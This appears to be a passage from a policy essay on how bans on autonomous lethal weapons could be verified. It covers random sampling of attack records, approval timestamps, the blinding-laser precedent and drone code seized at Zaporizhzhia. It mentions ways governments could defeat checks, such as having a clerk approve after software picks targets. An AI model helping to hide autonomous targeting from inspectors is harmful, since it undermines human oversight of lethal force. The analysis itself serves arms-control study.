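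They could read a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 5 per cent of a country's attacks were autonomous, a random sample of 60 records would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. The times in the records would also help expose operators who approve targets without examining them, such as one who approves every target within half a second.

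The method fails if a government never records the attack, or has a clerk press a key after the software has chosen. It also requires a country at war to hand its records to foreigners, probably months after the deaths. It could work better between governments that mainly want to reassure each other, as in the version of the two-player game where each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

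Some weapons bans hold without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no verification system, yet no country is known to have openly fielded one. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because they had other ways to stop a soldier. A drone that can attack through jamming is worth much more to them, so a similar ban on such drones would be harder to maintain.

The remaining evidence is what weapons leave on the battlefield, and it has so far settled little. In November 2026, experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons, while Brazil's delegate in Geneva insisted that they were already in use. The best evidence from Zaporizhzhia was the list of targets in the drones' code, which investigators could read only because the Russians hadn't encrypted it. If the Russians encrypt the code in their next drones, investigators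 won't be able to read such a list.
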